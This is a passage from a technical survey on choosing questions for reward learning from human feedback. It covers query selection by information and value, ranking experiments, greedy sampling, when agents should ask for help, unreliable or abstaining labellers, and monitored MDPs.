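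Statisticians have long had a related method for planning experiments. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as speed and gentleness. Fisher information describes how precisely an answer would determine the weights. For a comparison in which the features differ by $\Delta\phi$ and the model predicts a probability $p$ for the first option, Liu and colleagues give it as

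$$I(q)=p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

The model learns most from a question when the two clips are very different and the answer is hard to predict. At the start, when the model predicts 50% for every pair, comparing two clips that differ by two cups a minute gives four times as much information as comparing two that differ by one (1.0 versus 0.25). If the model later predicts 95% for the pair that differs by two, the information from that comparison drops to 0.19.

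Fisher information adds up across questions, so a developer can plan a whole batch at once. A D-optimal design picks the batch whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant. Suppose each question provides 0.25 units of information about either speed or gentleness. Two questions about speed give a determinant of 0.5 × 0 = 0, because the robot learns nothing about gentleness. One question about each gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the design picks one of each. The calculation treats the reward model as roughly linear around its current estimate. Liu and colleagues say that how well this works for deep networks has not been fully studied.

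### Questions whose answers change nothing

These scores measure how much the reward model would learn from an answer, but the purpose of asking is to help the agent act better. The table shows four comparisons the robot could request. For each one, the robot's ensemble is split into two equal halves, and the second column gives the probability that each half assigns to the first option.

| Question | Predictions | $p(1-p)$ | Variance | Expected information gain | Could the answer change the policy? |
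|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a cup, or carry it in exactly the same way | 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 bits | No |
| Carry cups singly, or on a tray | 80%, 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.28 bits | Yes |
| Knock a cup over, or drop it | 95%, 5% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 bits | No |
| Carry a cup, or throw it | 99%, 99% | 0.01 | 0 | 0 bits | No |

The third question scores highest on both variance and information gain. The two halves of the ensemble disagree strongly about whether knocking a cup over is worse than dropping it, and an answer would resolve that uncertainty. But the robot already avoids both, and will continue to do so whatever the oracle answers.

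The value of information, which Krueger and colleagues calculate for individual rewards, accounts for this. Suppose carrying cups singly earns 1.0 per round, stacking earns either 0.2 or 0.8, and using the tray earns either 0.8 or 1.1, with equal probability in each case. The robot is more uncertain about stacking, but stacking is worse than carrying singly either way, so an exact answer about it is worth nothing. An exact answer about the tray has a 50% chance of revealing an improvement of 0.1, so it is worth 0.05 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, asking about the tray is worthwhile if the query reduces the robot's total reward by less than 50.

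To score all 499,500 comparisons this way, the robot would have to work out its best policy after each possible answer, or almost a million policies, before asking its first question. An answer that is useless now may also matter later. If the owner moves to a house with stone floors, the robot may need to know that dropping cups is worse than knocking them over.

Developers therefore use rougher ways to keep questions relevant. Online querying does this to some extent, because the oracle judges only behaviour that the current policy produces. Cercola and colleagues combine a score that favours uncertain comparisons with one that favours strong candidates. In 38 simulated runs on a small optimisation problem, an equal mix of the two needed fewer queries than either score alone.

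### Evidence from language models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing questions for training a language model. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote responses, and an ensemble estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. The selection method then chose two responses for the oracle to compare. The oracle was a large language model that scored responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions.

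The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on four tests of the language model and one test of the reward model. The researchers estimate that differences below 0.008 in the third column or 0.02 in the fourth could be due to chance.

| How the method picks two responses | Responses judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
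|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four and a random one of the others | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A likely winner and a likely loser (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
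| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues developed DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two best methods that ask an oracle for only one comparison per prompt. DRTS draws one plausible set of scores from the ensemble and takes the response with the highest score, then draws another set and takes the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB takes the pair that would have the largest gap if one response were as good as the ensemble allows and the other as bad as it allows. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen in these ways than with 60,000 chosen at random, which is the basis for the paper's claim to need as little as one sixth of the data.

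The saving was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the original dataset. The saving also applies only to the oracle's work. Generating 30 responses to every prompt takes a lot of computing, and in these experiments the researchers had the judge score all the responses in advance to compare methods.

Choosing the most uncertain comparison gave a worse language model than choosing at random. It gave a slightly better reward model, but the difference of 0.019 is just too small to rule out chance. Melikidze and colleagues think a language model learns more from a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one than from two similar responses. DTS, for example, is good at finding strong responses but pairs them with each other. An answer about two similar responses may therefore help a reward model but give the language model little to learn from.

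DeltaQwen is an even stronger challenge to active selection because it doesn't need an oracle. It takes one response from a large model and one from a small model in the same family, and assumes the large model's response is better. It produced the best language model in the table but by far the worst reward model. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced DPO with either of two other training algorithms. Random selection did much better with those algorithms, though only with large datasets.

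### Ranking a fixed set of items

A different experiment favoured comparing items of similar quality. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, gave each of 100 items a hidden quality score and tested how well different methods recovered the scores. A program judged the comparisons, and it made more errors and declared more ties when two items were similar.

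Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. It begins with random pairs. After each round, it updates the estimated scores and picks new pairs with a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first item wins. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning. The tournament ends when no informative pairs are left.

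In tests with 100 random starting points, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The standard method, which picks pairs at random and fits the Bradley-Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. With very large budgets, comparing every pair of items several times worked best.

This result does not conflict with the one from *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because the tasks differ. Putting 100 items in exact order requires comparisons between neighbours, while a language model mainly has to learn what separates good responses from bad ones. A hundred items also make only 4,950 pairs, so the random method had to repeat each pair three or four times on average. An agent in training keeps producing new behaviour, so pairs would seldom repeat. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did not train an agent or query people. Close pairs have a further disadvantage with people, because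 people often find them impossible to judge.

Swiss InfoGain also needs several rounds, because each set of pairs depends on the previous answers. Random pairs can all be sent out on the first day, which matters if labellers would otherwise have to wait for the next round.

### When greedy sampling is enough

An agent may not need to seek out uncertain questions at all. Under certain conditions, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that it can learn quickly by treating its current best estimate as correct. This is called greedy sampling, and each round has four steps:

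1. The agent receives a prompt and writes one response with its current policy and another with a fixed reference policy, usually the model it started from.
2. The oracle compares the two responses.
3. The agent fits a preference model to all the answers so far.
4. It adopts the best policy according to that model, without any bonus for uncertain responses.

The regret of this method grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. In earlier results for this general kind of preference model, regret grew with $\sqrt{T}$. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles $\log T$ but multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by about 32.

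In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy agent can settle on a bad option and never find out that another was better. Here, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy prevents that. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability that the reference policy gives response $a$, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta f(a)}$$

where $f(a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The probability of any response can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$. The agent never completely stops producing a response that the reference policy could produce, so it keeps getting information about all of them without trying to.

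The same factor limits the guarantee, because the regret bound is multiplied by $e^{\eta}$. This multiplier is about 2.7 when $\eta = 1$ but about 22,000 when $\eta = 10$, which may make the bound too large to be useful. The proof also assumes that the true preference model is among the candidates the agent considers. Regret includes the penalty, so the "best" policy is only the best one that stays near the reference. If the reference policy produces an excellent response once in a million attempts and $\eta = 5$, even the best policy will produce it at most about 148 times in a million.

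Wu and colleagues also ran simulations in which greedy sampling did about as well as more complicated methods. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that elaborate exploration is always necessary. But in their setting the agent asks a question in every round for free, so the theorem doesn't help a developer decide which questions to leave out when answers are expensive.

### Choosing the form of question and the person

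A system can also choose how to ask. Burnat's system can request either a comparison of two designs or an adjustment. In an adjustment, the person says how much one feature would have to change before the two designs were equally good, which reveals how much that feature matters. The system picks the adjustment when

$$\frac{\text{information from the adjustment}}{\text{information from the comparison}}>\frac{\text{cost of the adjustment}}{\text{cost of the comparison}}$$

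Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort. An adjustment is therefore worthwhile if it provides more than 1.15 times as much information. In tests with simulated decision-makers, the system used adjustments for 20% of its questions on an easy problem and 35% on a hard one. On the hardest problems, its final recommendations had about 25% less regret than those of the other methods. These were design problems that didn't involve training an agent, so the percentages may not apply to agent training.

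Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a similar idea to robots that must avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The robot can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, rank two actions or demonstrate a safe one. It first groups similar situations and asks more questions in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then chooses a form of question based on how informative that form has been, its cost and how likely the person is to answer, with a bonus for forms it has rarely used.

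In four simulated tasks, this method did as well as or better than the alternatives, which included always using the least demanding form or the one most likely to get an answer. Corrections were the most useful single form, but they required the person to watch the robot continuously. When the robot was pushing a box, demonstrations followed by corrections worked better on a small budget, while the reverse order worked better in the vase task. The robot was told in advance how demanding each form would be and how often the person would respond, but a real robot would have to learn this. A program gave most of the answers, although one task used recordings of people playing an Atari game and of where they looked.

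When several people are available, the system can choose who should answer. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each person a reliability factor $\beta$, as in the reliability model from the first section, and select the question and the person together. In that model, the Fisher information from an answer is proportional to

$$\beta^2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ now depends on the person's reliability as well as the difference in reward. For two equally good clips, a person with a $\beta$ of 2 provides four times as much information as someone with a $\beta$ of 1, so it is worth paying up to four times as much for their answer. When the rewards differ by 2, the less reliable person actually provides more information (0.105 compared with 0.071). The more reliable person will almost certainly choose the better clip, while the other person's occasional mistakes help show how large the difference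 is.

This suggests sending close calls to experts and easy questions to cheaper labellers, but it assumes that each person is equally reliable on every subject. A lawyer may judge contracts very well and poems no better than anyone else. Liu and colleagues cite newer methods that let reliability vary with the type of question.

### Expert corrections during an episode

So far, the agent has chosen which past behaviour to ask about. An agent that can ask what to do next also has to decide when to stop and ask, because the same question may be useful only at some steps.

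Research on this problem grew out of imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A small mistake can take the agent into a situation the expert never showed it, where it is more likely to make another mistake. If a robot has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step, it has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps.

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The agent runs its own policy, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct actions, and the agent retrains on all the labels so far, then repeats the process with the new policy. The agent learns how to recover from its own mistakes, but the expert has to provide a great many labels.

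*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) describes later versions of DAgger that tried to reduce the human's work. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over, which requires fewer labels but constant attention. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot decides when to ask for help, and does so in unfamiliar or risky situations. Diff-DAgger uses a different kind of model to estimate the robot's uncertainty. All three still rely on an expert who can demonstrate the task.

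Query rules based on uncertainty fail when the agent is confident but wrong. Avraham and Mirsky tested three rules for when an agent should query an oracle, a program that knew the best action, in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (2024). The agent controlled the fuel supply of a simulated lunar lander while another program operated the engines. Under the entropy rule, the agent asked when it expected the answer to make it much more certain which action to choose. Under the utility rule, it asked when it gave its preferred action a probability below 95%. Under the third rule, it learned from experience whether to ask.

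| When the agent asked | Queries per 200 steps | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 34.3% |
| Entropy rule | 17.8 | 27.5% |
| Utility rule | 19.7 | 23.9% |
| Learned rule | 189.7 | 28.6% |
| Always, but only in training | 200 | 21.9% |
| Always, in training and testing | 200 | 0% |

The entropy and utility rules cut the number of queries by about 90% and kept part of the benefit. Failure rates varied by 10 to 12 percentage points between runs, so the differences between the three rules are too small to mean much. The lander's total reward was about the same with and without the oracle. The learned rule queried the oracle almost all the time, probably because its reward did not include a penalty for asking. When Schulze and Evans penalized every query, their simple learning agents stopped asking altogether.

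Avraham and Mirsky's other tasks show how confident mistakes arise. In one, the agent had to learn a sequence of actions, like the combination of a lock, and a wrong second action led to a dead end. With the entropy rule, the agent never failed in some runs and failed 98.5% of the time in others. In the bad runs, it had become confident in the wrong action, so the rule did not trigger a query. The utility rule reduced the average failure rate from about 40% to 1%. The learned rule did best in a task where the agent had to accept one failed step to succeed later, a need that neither of the other rules could detect.

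### Asking when progress stalls

Muraleedharan and J H propose SPARQ, a method in which the agent asks for help when its performance gets noticeably worse or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only if it has queries left in its budget, and it must wait a while after each one. Because the rule doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, a confidently wrong agent would still ask once its results stopped improving.

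They tested SPARQ with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, using an oracle that supplied the correct action. After 50,000 training steps, the results were:

| When the agent asked | Success rate | Share of budget used | Queries per success | Return minus query costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
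| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

Asking clearly helped, and SPARQ achieved full success with half as many queries as always asking. But always asking had the highest return, even after query penalties. Each query reduced the return by only 0.05, so the 0.67 queries that SPARQ saved per attempt added about 0.03 to its return, which was still 6.0 lower. If the agents had behaved the same way under other penalties, the penalty would have had to be about 9 per query, or 180 times as large, before SPARQ had a higher return than always asking.

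Random asking beat SPARQ no matter how heavily queries are penalized, because it earned a higher return with slightly fewer queries. Muraleedharan and J H explain that the task was so simple that help was about equally useful whenever it came. Their figures support this, since an agent that asked at every step made only 1.33 queries per success. A typical attempt apparently lasted one or two steps, which left almost no choice about when to ask. None of the methods came close to using up the budget. The researchers did not repeat the experiment across many random starting points, so gaps of a few points could be chance.

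SPARQ spread its queries more evenly than random asking, which could be easier on a human helper, and it might have a larger advantage in longer tasks. However, it needs a measure of progress that the agent can see without asking. The robot arm had one because it was rewarded for getting closer to the cube and for grasping it. If the oracle is the only source of reward, the agent would have to judge its progress using its reward model, whose predictions can keep improving while the agent's behaviour does not.

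### How quickly an answer loses its value

The best evidence on timing comes from agents carrying out tasks rather than from agents in training. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed an important detail from the instructions for office, programming and other software tasks, then supplied it at a fixed point during the work. They used 84 task versions and more than 6,000 runs.

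In the set of tasks where timing mattered most, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. When the researchers supplied the goal after 10% of the work, the success rate rose to 78%, almost the same as with complete instructions. The rate was 50% when they supplied it after 30% of the work, and supplying it after 70% no longer helped. Details about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through. Supplying them after 90% of the work gave worse results than never supplying them (25% compared with 33%), perhaps because the agents tried to change work that was nearly finished.

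When the language models in the study decided for themselves whether and when to ask, they asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A late question is less wasteful during training, because an answer that comes too late to help with one attempt can still be used as a label for the next.

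## Questions the oracle cannot answer clearly

A well-chosen question can still get an unclear answer or none at all. If the table robot's owner has to choose between two nearly identical clips, her choice may be nearly random, but it uses as much of the query budget as a clear answer would.

### Four problems and what to record

| Problem | Example | What the learner should record |
|---|---|---|
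| The options are too alike | Both clips show the robot setting a cup on the tray, half a second apart | A tie |
| The options cannot be compared | The robot spins on the spot in one clip and bumps into a wall in the other | Nothing, and the pair is dropped |
| The oracle errs or contradicts itself | The owner presses the wrong key, or prefers clip A in the morning and clip B in the evening | Each answer as given, with an allowance for errors |
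| No answer comes | The owner has left the room | A blank, which is different from a reward of zero |

In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues store each answer as a pair of numbers, one for each clip. A preference for the first clip is (1, 0), a preference for the second is (0, 1), and a tie is (0.5, 0.5). If the oracle skips a question, the software discards that question.

A tie teaches the reward model something, while a skip teaches it nothing. If $P$ is the predicted probability that the oracle prefers the first clip, training on an answer $(y_1, y_2)$ reduces the loss

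$$-y_1\ln P-y_2\ln(1-P)$$

For a tie, the loss is 1.20 when the model predicts 90% and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the model predicts 50%. Training on ties therefore brings the predicted rewards of the two clips together. If the owner had to pick a clip, training would push the rewards apart in favor of whichever one she guessed.

Lee and colleagues set their simulated oracle's thresholds for ties and skips at 10% of the average reward the current policy earns over the length of a clip. If the robot earns 400 in 1,000 steps, it averages 20 per 50-step clip, so both thresholds are 2. The oracle then declares a tie when two clips' total rewards differ by less than 2, and skips the question when both totals are below 2. The thresholds rise as the robot improves, so the oracle may later skip clips it would have judged at the start.

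People may also be unable to compare two clips that are both good, such as a fast one with a small spill and a slow one with no spill. Treating this as a tie can be a mistake. If the owner found the two clips equally good, a slightly smaller spill in the fast one should make her prefer it, but if she cannot compare speed with tidiness, that improvement may not help her decide.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked people to compare short routes of a delivery van on a grid and gave them separate buttons for "same" and "can't tell". The researchers kept the "same" answers and excluded the "can't tell" answers, though they note that these might contain usable information. After they removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

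Their work also shows that a simulated oracle can rate two routes as equal where a person would see a clear difference. Suppose the van loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both total −2, so an oracle that adds up rewards rates them equal. Most people would probably prefer the route that brings the van closer. In the study, people's choices depended on where each route began and ended as well as on the rewards along the way.

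Errors are harder to handle, because a single wrong answer looks the same as a right one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers by, in effect, storing every preference as (0.95, 0.05) instead of (1, 0). When Lee and colleagues tried this on a walking task in which 10% of the simulated answers were wrong, it barely helped.

Two opposite answers about the same pair visibly contradict each other, but the loss formula treats them exactly like two ties. The learner should therefore also store who gave each answer and when, so that it can distinguish one person who sees no difference from two people who want opposite things.

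### What unclear answers do to a budget

Information theory gives a way to price an unreliable answer. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand and the oracle is right with probability $p$, the answer carries

$$I(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information.

| How often the answer is right | Bits per answer | Answers needed to match one at 90% |
|---|---|---|
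| 100% | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 18 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 73 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

700 answers provide about 372 bits of information if the oracle is right 90% of the time, but only 20 bits if it is right 60% of the time. Getting 372 bits from the less accurate oracle would take about 12,800 answers. If each answer is a lawyer's comparison costing \$32, the total cost would rise from \$22,400 to about \$410,000.

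Judges of language models' responses probably fall between these extremes. In the two projects that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, pairs of judges agreed about 73% of the time. If the judges were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each was right about 84% of the time, so each answer provided roughly 0.36 bits of information.

Repeating an unclear question is a poor way to recover the missing information. If each person is right 60% of the time, it takes about 40 votes for the majority to be right 90% of the time, more than twice the 18 in the table. After the first few votes on a question, another vote usually adds little, so spreading the same effort over different questions usually provides more information.

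Letting the oracle skip questions can save much more. Suppose the owner can see which clip is better in 60% of pairs. If she skips the rest, the average query yields 0.6 bits of information. If she has to guess on the rest, she is right 80% of the time overall, but the robot can't distinguish her guesses from her other answers, so the average falls to 0.28 bits.

### Why agents ask about close pairs

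Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, tested how well people rank behaviour as the differences get smaller. Participants watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the clip in which the robot did the task better. For a running robot, for example, they were told to prefer the faster one. The closer the two clips were in true reward, the less often the participants' choices matched the true ranking.

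The researchers did the labelling themselves and knew the tasks well, so hired workers might do worse. They answered only 60 questions for each gap size. If 75% of the answers for one gap size were right, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so the general decline in accuracy is more reliable than any single value.

Software that selects pairs of clips by disagreement tends to choose pairs with nearly equal total rewards. Mu and colleagues prove this for an ensemble whose members all estimate a clip's total reward with the same amount of random error. This happens because, in the Bradley-Terry formula, a change in the reward difference greatly affects the probability that one clip is preferred when that probability is near 50%, but has very little effect near 0% or 100%.

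Suppose two reward models estimate the difference in reward between two clips, one of them 1 too high and the other 1 too low. If the true difference is 0, they predict probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the variance is 0.053. If the true difference is 4, they predict 99% and 95%, and the variance is 0.0004. The models' errors are the same size in both cases, but the variance is more than 100 times as high when the clips are close in reward.

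The proof does not cover the case where the ensemble is much less certain about some clips than others. If the robot has never tried a tray, its models may disagree strongly about a pair of clips that the owner would find easy to compare. Asking the owner about that pair would then be useful.

Lee and colleagues found that asking about close pairs can be worthwhile. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with 2,000 queries to an oracle that could declare ties. Choosing queries by uncertainty produced more ties than the other methods, but the robot earned more reward.

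The two results are compatible because the simulated oracles treat pairs of close attempts differently. Lee and colleagues' oracle labels such a pair a tie, which is accurate and helps the reward model. Mu and colleagues' oracle answers at random, which resembles a person who has to choose. Much of the harm may therefore come from the lack of an "equal" button, which would take almost no effort to add.

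### Ways to get clearer answers

S-EPOA stands for Skill-Enhanced Preference Optimization Algorithm. It tries to show the oracle behaviour that differs visibly and works in three stages:

1. Before asking anything, the agent practises without a task reward. It receives an artificial reward for developing many distinct ways of moving, called skills.
2. The software learns to predict the total reward of each skill, using the current reward model.
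3. It draws random pairs of clips, each pair from two different skills, and sends the oracle the pair with the highest score.

The score is

$$\left(1+|R_1-R_2|\right)\left(1+\mathrm{Var}[P]\right)$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards of the two skills and $\mathrm{Var}[P]$ is the ensemble's disagreement. The software rescales both the reward difference and the disagreement to run from 0 to 1. A pair with the maximum disagreement and no difference in reward scores 1 × 2 = 2, while a pair with 0.6 on both scores 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. The software would choose the second pair, although the ensemble is less uncertain about it.

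Mu and colleagues set their simulated oracle to guess whenever the total rewards of two attempts differed by less than 30% of the recent average. They measured how often it could tell the attempts apart.

| Task | Clear pairs, chosen by disagreement | Clear pairs, chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah | 33% | 48% |
| Running two-legged walker | 24% | 46% |
| Walking quadruped | 36% | 38% |
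| Running quadruped | 25% | 29% |

By the formula for $I(p)$, the average answer about the cheetah carried roughly 2.2 times as much information under S-EPOA, but the gain for the walking quadruped was only about 14%. On every task, more than half of the questions were still too close to answer clearly. The researchers also answered 20 questions themselves in each of three runs per method, and their answers matched the true ranking more often on the questions from S-EPOA.

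Agents trained with S-EPOA did better than those trained with four other methods on most of the simulated walking and running tasks, and did well on three robot-arm tasks. S-EPOA scored 444 after 500 answers, while SURF, which creates extra training examples from the clips people have already judged, scored 438 after 1,000. This suggests that S-EPOA needs about half as many answers, but SURF's scores varied by about 96 points between runs.

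Clearer questions account for only part of the improvement. On the running quadruped, the skill practice helped even when the software chose questions by disagreement, and S-EPOA also learned faster from an oracle that never guessed. But S-EPOA's agents practiced for 500,000 to a million steps before the first question, compared with 9,000 steps of training for PEBBLE, the standard method in the comparison. That much practice is reasonable for a simulated robot but could be far too much for a physical one.

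Two approaches from 2026 also avoid close comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues use ratings, so people do not have to rank two failures against each other. The best selection methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* pair a likely good response with a likely bad one, but an AI model judged the comparisons, so the experiment does not show how much easier people would have found them.

### When a hard choice reveals more

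An agent that avoided every difficult question would also lose information. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove that people's decisions under uncertainty can reveal preferences that easy decisions cannot.

Suppose the owner watches the robot carry a glass and can stop it at any time. Any owner would stop the robot if the glass were certain to fall, and nobody would if it were certain not to, so neither decision shows how much this owner minds a broken glass. If she steps in only once the chance of a fall reaches 20%, we can infer that she considers a broken glass four times as bad as a needless interruption.

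Laidlaw and Russell describe such a person with a threshold $c$. A needless intervention costs $c$, a missed one costs $1-c$, and the person intervenes when the probability that it is needed is at least $c$. To estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m\geq\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how often the person faces cases near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c=1$, and 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every case is certain, $p_c$ is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

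The theorem requires the learner to know the probabilities the person faced, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely true in practice. The person must also weigh possible losses by their probabilities, as expected-utility theory assumes, and people often do not. The person may ignore some of the evidence, but if the learner does not know which evidence, the number of decisions needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. The paper contains proofs but no data from people.

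This is consistent with Mu and colleagues' experiment, which involved a different kind of uncertainty. Their labellers gave unreliable answers because they could not see which clip was better. In Laidlaw and Russell's model, the person doesn't know what will happen but applies the same threshold every time, so the answer is reliable even in a close case. A good question would therefore offer a difficult trade-off between differences that are easy to see, such as a choice between a fast clip with a small but obvious spill and a slow, clean one. The adjustments in Burnat's system follow a similar idea by asking how much one feature must change before two designs become equally good.

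Knox and colleagues give another reason why perfectly clear answers can be insufficient. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, an oracle that ranks the outcomes without error puts the prize first, the safe option second and the loss last, so the agent cannot learn from any number of its answers whether to gamble.

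An oracle's error rate could reveal the size of the prize, but only if the oracle errs often enough. With a reliability factor β of 1, it would wrongly prefer the safe option to a prize of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a prize of 9 about once in 8,100. With a β of 0.1, it would choose the prize of 11 75% of the time and the prize of 9 71% of the time, a difference that could be detected with about a thousand answers. Asking people to judge the decision to gamble instead of its outcome would avoid the problem.

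### Learning from a refusal to answer

An oracle's refusal to answer can be informative. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies a learner that looks for the boundary between two categories by asking a labeler who may be wrong or abstain. For the table robot, the boundary could be the speed above which it carries a cup too fast. The owner can answer "fine", "too fast" or "I can't tell", and she gives the last answer more often as the speed gets closer to the boundary.

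With speeds on a scale from 0 to 1, the search works as follows:

1. The robot asks repeatedly about three speeds, which lie one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the range.
2. It compares how often the owner abstains. If she abstains clearly less often at the quarter mark than in the middle, the boundary is closer to the middle, so the robot rules out every speed below the quarter mark. It applies the same test at the three-quarter mark.
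3. It also compares the answers she does give. If she clearly tends to call the speed at the quarter mark fine, the boundary must be higher, and the robot again rules out the lowest quarter.
4. As soon as one of these tests gives a clear result, the robot keeps the remaining three quarters of the range and starts again.

Finding the boundary to within 0.01 takes 14 rounds. The robot doesn't need to know in advance how often the owner errs or abstains, because it keeps asking until the evidence is strong enough.

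The number of queries needed depends on how the abstention rate changes with distance from the boundary. Suppose that at distance $\Delta$ the owner answers with probability $\Delta^{\alpha}$, and that her answers are right slightly more than half the time, by a margin proportional to $\Delta^{\beta}$. To find the boundary to within $\varepsilon$, a learner that uses only her answers needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-\alpha-2\beta}$ queries, while one that also uses her abstentions needs about $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first learner needs about 10,000 queries and the second about 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

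Abstentions guide the search only if they become more common near the boundary. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the boundary is at 0.3 and the labeler abstains with probability $1-\sqrt{|x-0.3|}$. The abstention rate is 50% at a distance of 0.25, 70% at 0.09 and 90% at 0.01, so the learner can use the rising rate to tell that it is getting close. In another example, the rate is 68% everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Abstentions in that range don't help the learner locate the boundary, and it needs about three queries per answer.

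Yan and colleagues also show that abstaining is much less harmful than guessing. Suppose the owner knows the answer with probability $\Delta^{\gamma}$. The learner needs about $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$ queries if she abstains the rest of the time, and about $\varepsilon^{-2\gamma}$ if she guesses. When $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 100 queries versus 10,000. The learner needs more queries because guessing reduces the information in each answer. An owner who knows the answer one time in ten provides 0.1 bits per query if she abstains otherwise. If she guesses instead, she is right 55% of the time and provides only 0.007 bits.

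This is a good reason to tell labellers not to guess. But people also abstain because they are tired, busy or uncomfortable with the subject. If the owner often skips questions about slow speeds because those clips are boring, the robot could wrongly infer that the boundary is near. The guarantee rules this out by assuming that abstention never becomes more common further from the boundary.

The search also takes many more queries when the boundary depends on several features at once, such as speed, weight and the height of the cup. With $d$ features, Yan and colleagues' bounds grow by a further factor of $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/s}$, where $s$ measures how smooth the boundary is. With three features, $s=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that factor is 100.

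### Rewards that nobody can see

Sometimes the agent gets no answer no matter how often it asks. A camera may not cover part of the room, or the only supervisor may never work in the evening. In 2024, Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced monitored Markov decision processes to describe such problems. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task's states, actions and rewards. The monitored version adds a monitor, a separate system that determines which rewards the agent sees.

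The monitor has its own states and actions. For the table robot, the state could be whether the owner is in the room, and the actions could include pressing a button to call her. At each step, the robot chooses one action in the environment and one for the monitor. It then sees either the true reward for its work or a blank, written $\bot$, but never a false reward. The monitor can also have its own rewards, such as a penalty for calling the owner.

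A blank reward gives the robot no information about how well it did, but rewards it doesn't see still count, as in the active reinforcement learning of Krueger and colleagues. If the robot recorded a zero instead, it would learn that carrying plates is worthless whenever the owner is out. Incurring a query cost is not always enough to reveal a reward in this setting, because the agent may first have to reach a particular place, wait for someone or use a particular tool.

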